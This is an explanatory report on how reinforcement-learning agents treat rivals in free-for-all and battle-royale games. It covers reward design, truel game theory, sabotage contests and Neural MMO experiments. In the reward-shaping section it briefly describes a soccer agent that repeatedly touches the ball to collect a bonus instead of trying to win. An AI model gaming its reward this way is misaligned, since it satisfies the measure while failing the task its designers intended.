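# What reinforcement-learning agents learn in free-for-all and battle-royale games

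## Free-for-all games and how agents are trained to play them

A free-for-all is a game in which three or more players compete without teams and each receives a separate score. Researchers have trained computer programs to play many such games, including shooters, poker, mahjong and racing, and most of the published experiments date from 2016 to 2023. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Because every other player is a rival, a trained program might fight only the players who endanger it, or it might attack anyone in range, including players who could do it no harm. Whom it attacks probably depends largely on the reward, the number that the designers give the program to maximise.

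### Agents, policies and rewards

The agent is the program that plays the game, and its environment is everything else, including the other players. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the loop that these methods share. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and its policy selects an action. A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions or, more often, into probabilities of actions, such as 0.3 for firing and 0.7 for retreating. In most current work, the policy is a neural network, whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number and is often zero. An episode is one complete run of the game, from the opening position to an end point such as the agent's death or the end of the match.

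Training starts with a policy that chooses actions more or less at random. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights. One large family of algorithms compares the reward that followed an action with the agent's average reward from the same situation. The algorithm makes the action more probable if it did better than average and less probable if it did worse. This procedure doesn't require the agent to have a concept of an enemy. If firing at a neighbour tended to come before higher reward, the agent learns to fire at neighbours more often, whatever caused the higher reward.

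The quantity that the agent maximises is the return, the sum of its rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The discount factor also sets the agent's planning horizon. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds. An agent with a horizon this short has practically nothing to gain from removing a rival who would become dangerous a minute later.

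Trial and error also needs some randomness, since an agent that always took the action it currently rates highest might never discover a better one. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) notes that maximising expected reward alone tends to leave a policy stuck in a local optimum, a way of playing that no small change improves even though a very different one would score higher. A common remedy is an entropy bonus, with which the agent maximises the game's reward plus a weighted measure of its policy's randomness, as *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) describes.

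This kind of randomness can produce pointless attacks. Murphy gives figures for a related technique, Boltzmann exploration, which selects each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated reward. If two actions have estimated rewards of 1 and 9, the agent almost never takes the worse one, but if the estimates are 4.90 and 5.10, it takes the worse one 45% of the time. So if shooting a passer-by barely reduces the agent's reward, a policy with built-in randomness may keep doing it quite often, and training will do little to discourage this.

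Many games give a reward only at the end, which makes learning slow. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. But the agent may learn to collect these rewards instead of trying to win. In Murphy's example, a soccer agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball learns to touch it over and over. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping avoids this problem. The designer assigns every game state s a potential Φ(s), and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The agent loses the extra reward for entering a good position when it leaves, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

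That result applies to the best possible policy, which training may fall well short of. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) applied this kind of shaping to one-on-one games of Generals.io, a strategy game, using a potential that rises as the agent's land, army and castles grow relative to the opponent's. Without shaping, the agent quickly settled into massing its army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off with good defence. With shaping, it built up material, avoided unnecessary risks and won 71.9% of its games against the unshaped self-play agent. The reward for winning was the same in both cases, so the unshaped agent's extra aggression, which was less effective, seems to have come from how it learned.

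*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training an agent against copies or past versions of itself. The opponents therefore improve as the agent does. Often a single network controls every player. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that in competitive games, sharing weights this way is a simple form of self-play, provided that the network also receives a label for the player it is controlling. Although the copies share weights, in a free-for-all each copy's actions are credited only from that copy's own score, so training does not push the network to spare its other copies.

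In self-play, training itself determines how dangerous an agent's rivals are. Shooting first may be the best reply to copies that shoot on sight, but it could waste ammunition among peaceful ones. Murphy reports a proof that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can do better by changing only its own. In more general games, self-play can cycle between strategies without settling, so the attack rate recorded at the end of training may partly depend on when the researchers stopped.

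### The formats, and what a third player changes

A deathmatch is a free-for-all shooter in which killed players soon return and the score counts kills. The match ends at a time limit or when someone reaches a set number of kills. A kill removes a rival only briefly, so it is valuable mainly for the point. Video-game players often use "deathmatch" and "free-for-all" as synonyms, and some research papers use "free-for-all" even for two agents, but the distinctions are worth keeping.

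In a battle royale, dozens of players, sometimes hundreds, start with little or no equipment on a large map, search it for weapons and try to be the last one alive. Eliminated players stay out of the match. Some versions pit small teams against one another. The safe area shrinks as the match goes on, and the game harms or eliminates players who remain outside it. This forces the survivors to meet eventually and prevents two cautious players from hiding at opposite ends of the map indefinitely. An agent can have a reason to attack a player who is doing nothing to it, because a distant rival who poses no danger early on may be the last opponent left, and a dead rival's equipment is usually free for anyone to take.

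The rewards that designers write for fighting games show most clearly how a two-player game differs from a free-for-all. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes FightLadder, a set of one-against-one fighting games in which the agent's reward rises when its opponent loses health and falls when the agent does. The agent has only one possible target, and hurting it always adds to the reward. A weight on the opponent's losses controls how aggressive the learned agents become. The default is 3 in Street Fighter II and 1 in Street Fighter III. At a weight of 3, if both fighters lose ten points of health in an exchange of blows, the agent still comes out 20 points ahead, before scaling and bonuses.

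In two-team games, a rival's loss can also be an agent's gain. In *TABX* (2026), a simulator for team battles, teammates share a reward that follows the difference between the two sides' average health. However, the penalty of −1 for losing the battle often makes agents avoid combat altogether, because the possible gain isn't worth the risk. *TABX* discourages this by counting a tie on health at the time limit as a defeat for the agents' team.

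In a game with more than two players, a player does not necessarily gain when a rival loses. Suppose that A wounds B and takes some damage in return. C, who did nothing, now faces two weaker opponents and may benefit more from the attack than A does. This can happen even in a zero-sum game, where the players' payoffs add up to zero, because everything B loses may go to C. Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018), in *Pommerman*, presented a four-player bombing game partly for this reason. Its free-for-all version "does not reduce to a 1v1 game", they wrote, and much of the theory of two-sided games does not apply to it. Whether an attack is still worth the damage depends on how the game rewards players.

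### Six kinds of reward

Designers of free-for-alls have used six main kinds:

- A survival reward pays a fixed amount for every time step that the agent is alive.
- A last-survivor reward pays only the one agent left at the end.
- A kill reward pays for each rival eliminated, whoever the rival is.
- A money reward is the agent's winnings or losses in chips or another currency of the game.
- A placement reward depends on finishing position: first, second, third and so on.
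- A relative-score reward is the agent's own score minus the average score of its rivals.

Many games reward agents both for defeating opponents and for surviving. *ROAR* (2026), for example, is a benchmark that places large multimodal models (systems that process images as well as text) in a multiplayer shooter. In its competitive level, an agent's final reward is 0.75 times the share of opponents it has defeated plus 0.25 times the share of the match it has survived. In a match of four, each defeated opponent adds 0.25 to the reward, as much as surviving the whole match. The reward for defeating an opponent is the same whether that opponent was attacking or standing still.

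### Harmless rivals and needless attacks

Imagine a baker at a Saturday market where every stallholder cares only about her own takings. Another baker nearby sells similar bread, and a man at the far end sells umbrellas. The second baker is a threat, since every loaf she sells may be one that the first does not. The umbrella seller is a non-threatening rival, meaning that the first baker's expected takings do not noticeably fall if she leaves him alone. Cutting down his awning would be a needless attack, meaning one that does not raise the attacker's expected reward, because she would lose a few minutes of trade and gain nothing.

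An attack on a harmless trader is not always needless. Suppose the market offered a prize to any trader who forced another to close. Cutting the awning would then be profitable, and so no longer needless, even though the umbrella seller would be as harmless as before. An attack on the second baker, who is a threat, is still needless if the attacker loses more than they gain from it.

In reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy. An attack is needless when Q(s, attack) is no higher than Q(s, leave alone). A rival is non-threatening when leaving it alone lowers the agent's expected return very little compared with a game without that rival. Both definitions depend on the particular reward and opponents, so neither describes a fixed property of a player or type of action.

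A recording of a match shows who shot whom, but not which of three explanations for the attack is right. The attack may be a means to reward, because it earns a kill bonus, gains equipment or removes a danger that would have grown. It may be a by-product of unfinished learning, left over from random exploration or from a habit that training has not yet corrected. Or the agent may seek harm for its own sake, in the sense that it keeps attacking even when this lowers its own reward, after learning has settled and exploratory randomness is turned off.

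Researchers can partly tell whether attacks benefit an agent or result from incomplete training by comparing its reward with and without them, or by training it longer to see whether they fade. But fewer attacks do not necessarily mean better learning. Resnick and colleagues warn of a local optimum in Pommerman in which an agent avoids blowing itself up by never laying a bomb, which leaves it unable to destroy anyone.

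The third explanation is hard to apply to an agent trained with a kill reward, because the harm is itself the rewarded event. One could describe such an agent as seeking harm for its own sake, but a more informative test is to remove the kill reward and continue training. If the attacks die away, they were a means to the reward. If they persist at first, training may not yet have changed the network's weights enough. If they persist for a long time despite real disadvantages to the agent, it is still more likely that the researchers overlooked a benefit or that the policy is stuck in a local optimum, because the learning algorithm favours actions only on the basis of reward.

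## When harming a rival pays with three or more players

This section uses simple models to work out how a good player's reasons to attack depend on the kind of reward. Calculations without a cited source are original to this report.

### Being the last survivor

Suppose that N equally strong players remain in a game with a last-survivor reward. Each player wins with probability 1/N. If one of them dies, every other player's chance rises to 1/(N − 1), a gain of

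1/(N − 1) − 1/N = 1/(N(N − 1)).

If all players are equally likely to win, eliminating one raises each survivor's chance of winning from 25% to 33.3% in a four-player game, but only from 1% to 1.01% in a hundred-player game. The bystanders gain as much as the attacker, who took all the risk.

If an attack kills the attacker with probability d and otherwise succeeds, the attacker's chance of winning becomes (1 − d)/(N − 1). This is better than 1/N only if d is below 1/N, so the attack is worth a risk of up to 50% in a duel, 25% in a game of four and 1% in a game of a hundred.

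Economists have noticed the same problem with sabotage. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, studied lobbying contests in which a contestant can either improve its own performance or damage a particular rival's, and concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, explains that a contestant keeps the whole benefit of working harder but shares the benefit of weakening a rival with the other contestants.

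The 1/N limit applies to a rival who would have left the attacker alone. If the rival would otherwise kill the attacker with probability q, ignoring it is worth only (1 − q)/N, and the acceptable risk of attacking rises to 1/N + q(N − 1)/N. For q = 20%, the acceptable risk is 40% in a game of four and 20.8% in a game of a hundred. The threat accounts for nearly all of that risk in the large game, while in the small one it is worth accepting a 25% risk to eliminate even a peaceful rival.

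Players are rarely equal, so suppose that each one's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. With strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the chances are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The player of strength 3 can improve its 30% as follows:

| Rival removed | New chance of winning | Highest acceptable risk of dying |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 | 3/9 = 33.3% | 10% |
| Strength 2 | 3/8 = 37.5% | 20% |
| Strength 4 | 3/6 = 50% | 40% |

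In the last column, the highest acceptable risk equals the victim's own chance of winning. The strongest rival is therefore the most valuable target, but the weakest is the better choice if it can be killed safely and attacking the strongest carries a risk of more than one in three.

No rival is completely harmless under this reward, because the agent can't win while anyone else is alive. A rival with very little chance of winning is the closest to harmless, and removing it gains the agent very little.

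Research on contests between people mostly finds that stronger contestants attract more sabotage. Amegashie reports that in models by Chen (2003) and Münster (2007), the ablest contestant suffers the most sabotage. In laboratory experiments by Harbring and colleagues (2007), high-ability contestants sabotaged one another more than they sabotaged low-ability ones. Team contests may be different. In a model by Gürtler (2008), each team sabotages only the other team's least able members, because a small change in those members' effort affects their team the most. That result depends on how teammates' efforts combine, and it may not apply to squads in a battle royale.

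### The truel

So far, a player's chance has depended only on who is still alive. It also depends on whom the others are attacking, and the truel is the simplest game that shows this. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, give the rules of the random-order version:

1. Chance selects one of the surviving players.
2. That player chooses a target and eliminates it with a fixed probability, the shooter's accuracy.
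3. The players repeat these steps until only one remains.

*Distribution of winners in truel games*, by Toral and Amengual, finds that the equilibrium is for each player to aim at the stronger of its two opponents. If players A, B and C have accuracies of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, A aims at B, while B and C both aim at A. When they play this way, A wins 29.0% of games, B wins 34.8% and C, the least accurate, wins 36.2%.

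These figures follow from the players' accuracies. B has one attacker with an accuracy of 1.0, while A has two whose accuracies add up to 1.3, so A dies first with probability 1.3/2.3, or 56.5%. In the duel that follows, each survivor's chance of winning is proportional to its accuracy. If A dies first, B beats C with probability 0.8/1.3, or 61.5%. If B dies first, A beats C with probability 1.0/1.5, or 66.7%. So A wins 43.5% × 66.7% = 29.0% of all games, B wins 56.5% × 61.5% = 34.8%, and C wins the rest.

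Amengual and Toral calculate the results for all eight combinations of targets. The table below shows the equilibrium, the three ways a single player can depart from it, and the result when everyone picks targets at random.

| Choice of targets | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All aim at the stronger opponent | 29.0% | 34.8% | 36.2% |
| A aims at C instead | 24.2% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
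| B aims at C instead | 48.3% | 28.8% | 22.9% |
| C aims at B instead | 43.5% | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| All aim at random | 43.5% | 34.8% | 21.7% |

The first row is an equilibrium because each player who changes target does worse. But changing target lowers C's own chance by only 1.1 percentage points, even though it raises A's by half. A program learning to play as C would need to try each target in roughly 15,000 games before a difference that small exceeded two standard errors. So a trained agent might not have learned whom to shoot, even where theory gives a definite answer.

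The truel also shows that a successful attack can hurt the attacker. With all three players alive, C's chance of winning is 36.2%. Killing A raises it to 38.5%, but killing B lowers it to 33.3%. While all three are alive, B shoots only at A, which helps C more than B's death would.

### When to hold fire

In the random-order truel, no player gains by deliberately missing. A fixed order can change this, because a player who misses on purpose may get the first shot in the final duel. Flitney and Abbott, in *Quantum two and three person duels*, begin with a non-quantum truel in which Alice shoots first, then Bob, then Charles. Alice hits with probability 1/3, Bob with probability 2/3, and Charles never misses. Bob and Charles aim at each other for as long as both are alive.

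Suppose that Alice fires into the air. Bob then kills Charles with probability 2/3, which leaves Alice with the first shot in a duel against Bob. She wins that duel with probability 3/7. If Bob misses, Charles kills him, and Alice has one shot at Charles before he kills her too. Her overall chance is

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or 39.7%.

Flitney and Abbott put her chance of winning at 59/189, or 31.2%, if she shoots at Charles instead, and at 50/189, or 26.5%, if she shoots at Bob. She does worse in both cases because a hit would hurt her. Killing Charles gives Bob the first shot in the duel and leaves Alice with a chance of only 1/7, while killing Bob means that Charles kills her next.

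Holding fire isn't always right for the weakest player, even when it shoots first. Toral and Amengual give an exact condition, which reproduces earlier work by the game theorist Marc Kilgour. If the accuracies are a > b > c and the players shoot in the order C, B, A, then C should fire into the air when

a²(1 − b)²(1 − c) < b²c + ab(1 − bc).

With Flitney and Abbott's accuracies, the left side is 0.07 and the right side is 0.67, so C should wait. With accuracies of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.05, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 0.10, so C should shoot at A. B is then too poor a shot for C to rely on it to remove A.

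Flitney and Abbott find that if all three players are perfect shots and the game has no time limit, nobody wants to shoot first, since whoever kills one opponent becomes the other's target. This stalemate can last forever. But their model assigns some value to surviving alongside others. If only the last survivor is rewarded, an endless stalemate earns nothing, and the shrinking safe area in a battle royale would break it anyway. With a fixed number of rounds, the weakest player may do better by helping to eliminate the strongest near the end.

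The strongest players do even worse when there are more than three players. Amengual and Toral simulated games of up to 50 players with random accuracies, in which everybody aimed at the most accurate remaining opponent. With four players, the first to die was most often the most accurate. The most common accuracy among winners was about 0.45 with four players and moved towards zero in larger games.

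These simulations assumed the targeting rule rather than deriving it. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (Mastrakoulis and Kehagias, 2024) proved that a fixed-order shooting game has an equilibrium for any number of players, but finding it requires solving a system of nonlinear equations. Players in that game also have to shoot every turn, so the result doesn't show when a player in a larger game should hold fire. "Aim at the strongest" is probably best treated as a rule of thumb when there are more than three players.

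### Staying alive

Under a survival reward, killing a rival is useful only if it helps the agent live longer.

If an agent has a 2% chance of dying at each time step, its expected lifetime without discounting is 50 steps. If one rival accounts for a quarter of that risk, removing the rival lowers the total to 1.5% and extends the expected lifetime to about 67 steps. An attack is then worthwhile if its chance of killing the attacker is below 25%, the rival's share of the total risk. Attacking a rival that poses no danger isn't worth any risk of death.

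Danger in this sense includes competition for food as well as shooting. When food is scarce, a rival that never attacks can still shorten the agent's life by eating food the agent needs, so it may be worth attacking. The same rival is harmless when food is plentiful.

Peace may still be hard to learn. In *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel*, Kehagias (2023) analysed a two-player shooting game with a survival reward, where both players can shoot at the same time. If their choices don't depend on what happened earlier, there are exactly two equilibria, one where neither player ever shoots and one where both always shoot. For accuracies of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, Kehagias's formulas imply that players who always shoot get 34% of the reward that players who never shoot get.

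But the peaceful equilibrium is fragile. Shooting makes no difference against an opponent who never shoots, but shooting every turn is strictly better than holding back if the opponent shoots even rarely. An agent that still fires at random during training could therefore be enough to lead its opponent to shoot every turn.

Retaliation can make peace more stable. Kehagias shows that, for any discount factor between 0 and 1, it is also an equilibrium for each player to hold fire until the other shoots and then shoot back for the rest of the game. Agents must be able to remember or recognise an attack to use this strategy, and the analysis covers only two players, so it's unclear how well the strategy would work in a free-for-all.

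### Kills, loot and money

A kill reward removes the bystander problem because the whole reward goes to the killer. Suppose each kill is worth 1, an attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacker dies with probability d. If V is the future reward the attacker loses by dying, the attack is worth p − dV.

Suppose an agent expects to make three more kills if it stays alive. Attacking an unarmed bystander, with a 0.9 chance of a kill (p) and a 0.05 chance of dying (d), is worth 0.9 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.75 kills. Attacking an armed rival, with p = 0.5 and d = 0.4, is worth 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.7 kills. The agent should therefore attack the bystander and avoid the armed rival.

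In a deathmatch, dying matters less because the player soon returns. If a death is only as bad as losing 0.2 kills, the two attacks are worth 0.89 and 0.42. The agent should then attack both rivals but still prefer the bystander. Attacks on harmless rivals are therefore not needless here. An agent might also attack a dangerous rival to protect its future kills.

Loot has a similar effect even when kills earn no reward. In the earlier last-survivor game with strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, suppose that whoever kills a player takes its strength. If the player of strength 3 kills the weakest, its strength becomes 4 and its chance of winning rises from 30% to 40%, rather than to 33.3% without loot. Loot raises the acceptable risk of dying from 10% to 25%. The bystanders now gain nothing, because their own strength and the total strength in the game are both unchanged. Weak players who carry good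 equipment therefore become attractive targets.

A money reward works in much the same way, except that the agent doesn't need to eliminate anyone. In a poker cash game, a chip won from a beginner is worth as much as a chip won from an expert, so the agent should take money from whoever gives it up most readily. Bankrupting a weak player earns it nothing extra and may remove a source of income. The agent might also profit by cooperating with one opponent against another.

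### Finishing place

With a placement reward, what matters is the number of rivals who finish ahead. An agent's expected place is

1 + the sum, over all rivals, of the probability that each finishes ahead of it.

If every step up the ranking is worth the same, harming a rival helps an agent only by making that rival less likely to finish ahead of it. Suppose a racer in third place is one second behind the car in second and half a minute from both the leader and the car in fourth. Delaying the car in second by two seconds gains the racer a place, but delaying either of the other cars by that much gains nothing. The best targets are therefore rivals whose standing is close to the agent's, and a good player has no reason to harm a rival far behind.

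In games that rank players by order of elimination, any living rival could still finish ahead of the attacker. With four equal players, the average place is 2.5. If one dies, the average for the other three improves to 2. Assuming that an attacker who dies finishes last among the N players alive before the attack, attacking is worthwhile if the risk of dying is below 1/N, the same limit as under the last-survivor reward.

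If the steps are unequal, players have most reason to fight over the largest ones. Amegashie describes an experiment that fits this. In Harbring and Irlenbusch (2005), groups of four people competed for ranked prizes, and sabotage increased when the winner's prize was larger.

Prizes for several places, unlike winner-takes-all prizes, can also make a fight leave both fighters worse off on average. Gilbert (2009), in *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion*, proved this for a standard model of poker tournaments. In the model, a player's chance of finishing first equals its share of the chips. The model calculates the chance of finishing second by removing the winner's chips and applying the same rule to the remaining players, and so on down the ranking. Gilbert showed that, when more than one place pays and the prizes aren't all equal, a fair bet between two players lowers the expected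 prize of both and raises everyone else's.

For example, suppose three players have equal stacks of chips, and first place pays 2, second place 1 and third place nothing. Each player expects 1. Two of them then bet all their chips on a coin toss. The loser finishes third and gets nothing. The winner now has two-thirds of the chips and, if a player's chance of finishing first equals their share of the chips, expects 2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 5/3. Since each bettor has an even chance of winning the toss, the bet lowers their expected payout from 1 to 5/6. It raises the third player's from 1 to 4/3.

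If only first place paid, the same toss would leave all three players' expected prizes unchanged. A placement reward thus gives players an extra reason to avoid evenly matched fights and leave them to others. The result does not always hold, and Gilbert gives a counterexample with three bettors in which a bystander loses. *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model* (2025) reports earlier evidence that the model undervalues large stacks, so winning a big confrontation may be worth somewhat more than the calculation suggests.

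### Relative score and spite

Under a relative-score reward, destroying one of any rival's points lowers the average score of the agent's N − 1 rivals by 1/(N − 1), so the agent's reward rises by the same amount.

| Players | Reward for destroying one point | Reward for stealing one point | Points an attack must destroy for each point it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | more than 1 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | more than 5 |
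| 128 | 0.008 | 1.008 | more than 127 |

In a two-player game, destroying one of the opponent's points is as good as scoring one. With N players, it's worth only 1/(N − 1) as much to the attacker, and each bystander gains the same amount. That is a fifth of a point with six players and almost nothing with 128, so an attack in a large game does little for the attacker unless the attacker keeps what the victim loses.

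Under this reward, even a rival that never attacks anyone can be a threat, because the points it collects lower the agent's reward. That rival may be worth attacking in a small game, but in a game of 128 it has little effect on the agent's reward unless it scores an enormous amount.

Evolutionary theory also predicts this pattern. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, a player who switches to another can't do better than the rest. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended this idea from infinite to finite populations and found that stable behaviour in finite populations is "spiteful", meaning that players act partly to reduce their competitors' payoffs. The effect is stronger in smaller populations.

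In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) define a strategy as stable if no player can deviate from it and get a higher expected payoff than the players who keep to it. Stability therefore depends on the difference between the deviator's payoff and the others', which has the same form as a relative score.

Suppose everyone in a population scores 10, and one player discovers an action that lowers its own score by 1 point and one rival's by 3. That player now scores 9. In a population of three, the others average 8.5, so the spiteful player is ahead of them. In a population of four, the others also average 9, so it breaks even. In a population of six, they average 9.4, so it is behind.

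Konrad and Morath apply this reasoning to countries that can split a resource peacefully or fight over it. Countries with evolutionarily stable strategies refuse some peaceful divisions that would leave them better off than fighting, because fighting hurts their rivals even more. They accept fewer peaceful divisions when there are fewer countries.

A later paper, *Prejudice driven spite* (2025), models the ultimatum game and also finds less spite in larger groups. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Under strong selection, spite was less common in a population of 100 than in populations of 10 or 20. According to work by Morgan and Steglitz, described in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024), the standard evolutionary model rules out spite in very large populations.

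Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make agents spiteful, because an agent that learns only from its own score gains nothing when a rival's score falls. But a designer who repeatedly keeps only the agents that outscore the others in small matches may be selecting for spite without writing it into the reward.

### What the rewards predict

The predictions assume good play, but training may not produce it when the difference in reward is as small as C's in the truel.

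They also assume that players know one another's strengths. Under a last-survivor reward, an agent that can't tell strong rivals from weak ones would have to treat them as equals and accept about the same risk for each. Under a kill reward, it may only need to see that a rival is nearby and facing the other way.

Finally, they assume that no reputation carries over from one game to the next. If players recognised each other, an attack in one game could bring revenge in a later one, or it could frighten others into keeping their distance. Amegashie reports that in experiments by Harbring and colleagues, people sabotaged each other less when the others could see who was responsible. Programs that meet unlabelled opponents in every match don't have this reason to hold back.

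| Reward | Predicted target | Predicted treatment of a non-threatening rival |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The rival that adds most to the agent's danger, including by using up scarce food | Leave it alone unless it carries something useful |
| Last survivor | The strongest rival, unless attacking it is too risky | Usually leave it to others; attack if the risk is below its own chance of winning |
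| Kill | The easiest victim | Attack it, often before anyone else |
| Money | Whoever gives up the most money at the least cost | Take its money, with no added reason to eliminate it |
| Placement | Rivals close to the agent in the ranking | Leave it alone if it will almost certainly finish behind anyway |
| Relative score | Whoever loses the most points for each point the attack costs | Attack if it's cheap and the game is small; with 128 players, attack almost only to steal |

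## Neural MMO and the reward for staying alive

An agent rewarded for surviving can have good reason to attack a rival that would never attack it, because the rival may carry something useful or eat food the agent needs. Both reasons apply in Neural MMO. In *Neural MMO* (2019), Suarez, Du and colleagues modelled the game on massively multiplayer online games, where many people share a lasting world and compete for its resources. The first version rewarded agents only for staying alive. Later versions and competitions added teams, points for kills and assigned tasks.

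### Food, water and three ways to attack

The world is a grid of tiles, and time passes in steps called ticks. Up to 128 agents live in it at once. Each one enters at a random place on the edge of the map with 10 points of health, 32 units of food and 32 of water. On every tick:

1. The agent observes the 15 × 15 block of tiles around it, including the health, food, water and position of every agent in the block.
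2. It chooses a movement (one tile north, south, east or west, or none) and an attack style.
3. It uses up one unit of food and one of water. It loses a point of health if its food has run out, and another if its water has.
4. If it is still alive, it receives a reward of 1.

An agent that never finds food or water dies after about 37 ticks. Stepping onto a forest tile yields 5 units of food and strips the tile, which then has a 2.5% chance of regrowing on each tick. Regrowth takes 40 ticks on average, so an agent needs the whole yield of at least eight forest tiles to feed itself, and food can run short in a crowded world. Standing next to a water tile yields 5 units of water, and water never runs out.

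The three attack styles trade damage against range:

| Style | Damage | Range in tiles | Other effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 10 | 1 | None |
| Ranged | 2 | 1–2 | None |
| Mage | 1 | 1–3 | Freezes the target in place for two ticks |

Each point of damage also moves one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker, which makes weak victims attractive as a source of supplies. A melee hit kills a healthy agent and can bring in 10 units of each, as much food as two forest tiles. That could keep an agent about to starve alive for ten more ticks, but it is worth very little to a well-fed agent beside a forest, which would have no need to attack unless the victim was dangerous or was eating scarce food. The 2019 results don't separate attacks by hungry agents from attacks by well-fed ones.

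Newcomers are immune to attack for their first 15 ticks. Suarez and colleagues wanted to prevent a practice from commercial games in which players wait at the entry points and kill others as they arrive, because it makes for uninteresting play. The rule also removed the clearest case of a helpless victim. A newcomer has full food and water but has had no time to find a safer position, so attacks on newcomers would have helped show how agents treat rivals who can't yet do much to them.

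### Crowded worlds and merged servers

The researchers trained small neural networks with a basic policy-gradient method. A discount factor of 0.99 gave the agents a planning horizon of about 100 ticks. Each experiment ran in 100 worlds at once, and a new agent entered every world each tick until the world was full.

Four experiments varied crowding by limiting each world to 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents, divided into one, two, four or eight populations of up to 16. Each population learned separately, and its agents shared one network's weights.

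Average lifetimes from these experiments are not comparable, since surviving among 127 skilled rivals is harder than surviving among 15 poor ones. The researchers therefore borrowed the practice of merging the players of two servers from commercial online games. They put the trained agents from two experiments into the same world and compared how long each group lived. Agents from the more crowded setting always lived longer.

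The number of agents and the number of populations rose together, so the tournaments can't show which mattered more. The advantage does not seem to come from easier training, since every experiment used the same amount of experience per update and more populations had to share it in the more crowded settings.

The researchers also held tournaments, with combat switched on, between agents trained with combat and agents trained only to forage. Every combat-trained population did better than every foraging population. So even when the reward was only for staying alive, learning to fight helped agents survive among others that could fight. The benefit could have come from stealing food, killing dangerous neighbours or staying out of their reach.

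### Spreading out and settling in separate regions

On a fixed map, the agents covered more ground as their numbers rose. Suarez and colleagues attribute this to competition, because an agent with enough food nearby has no reason to explore unless others are eating that food. The effect was less clear on randomly generated maps, where populations of every size explored well.

Agents spread out this way even when they can't be attacked. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, switched off combat and trained agents in worlds that held at most 4, 32 or 256 of them. As the cap rose, the average distance agents travelled from their starting points increased from 7.7 tiles to 11.4 and then 15.4, and their average lifetime increased from 89 ticks to 144 and then 227. Agents from the smallest worlds had learned to live off the area around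 their starting points, and many starved when the researchers put more of them together.

The number of populations separately affected how agents spread across the map. In the 2019 experiments, a single population tended to follow one long path into the map, whereas eight populations followed many shorter paths and settled in different regions. The researchers' explanation is that agents with the same weights can't outcompete one another, so each population looks for an area with enough food for all its members. In a large, rich world, avoiding rivals may well be a better way to stay alive than fighting them.

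However, the 2019 paper notes that clear regions appear only where meeting other agents is unfavourable, a condition the researchers imposed when they measured exploration. The regions were much less distinct where combat gave agents mixed reasons to approach one another. The separation of populations is therefore evidence that agents can learn to avoid rivals when contact is unfavourable, but not that a survival reward generally keeps them apart.

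### How agents valued a neighbour

Suarez and colleagues also examined how the presence of another agent changed the network's estimate of an agent's survival. Alongside the policy, they trained a value function, which estimates the return from a given situation. Because the only reward was 1 per tick, this value was a discounted estimate of how long the agent would live. They placed an agent at the centre of an imaginary patch of map, added a second agent at each visible position in turn, and recorded the value each time.

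After a few minutes of training, the maps showed a bull's-eye pattern that the researchers interpret as avoidance. In preliminary runs where the network chose its own targets, small squares of high value appeared around the agent instead, with sizes that matched the ranges of the attack styles. The network predicted a longer life when another agent was close enough to attack.

The agents may have learned to treat neighbours as a supply of food and water, which would explain this. But a value function reflects whatever tends to occur together in training, so if agents often gathered where food was plentiful, a neighbour could also have raised the estimate by being a sign of a good location. The maps varied only the neighbour's position, so they don't show whether a weak neighbour raised the estimate more than a strong one.

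### Fighting with the target already chosen

The researchers deliberately made melee attacks too strong to check that the agents would respond. One hit kills, so whoever strikes first wins. The agents learned to keep their distance, move sideways around an opponent and strike opportunistically at the edge of their attack range. They also learned to choose an effective attack style.

One would expect a survival reward to produce this caution. Any rival within one tile can kill a healthy agent immediately, so at close range almost every rival is a threat, even one that has been peaceful until then.

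In the main combat experiments, the game aimed each attack at the agent with the lowest health, so the agents didn't choose whom to hit. A recording of these matches would show agents consistently attacking the weak, but this wouldn't be evidence of what they had learned, because the researchers had coded that preference into the game.

An agent also could not easily refrain from attacking. The movement options include standing still, but the only attack options are melee, ranged and mage. An agent could apparently spare a neighbour only by staying out of reach or by choosing a style whose range was too short. The experiments therefore show how agents learned to position themselves and which weapons they used, but they show little about when agents would have chosen to attack and nothing about which victims they preferred.

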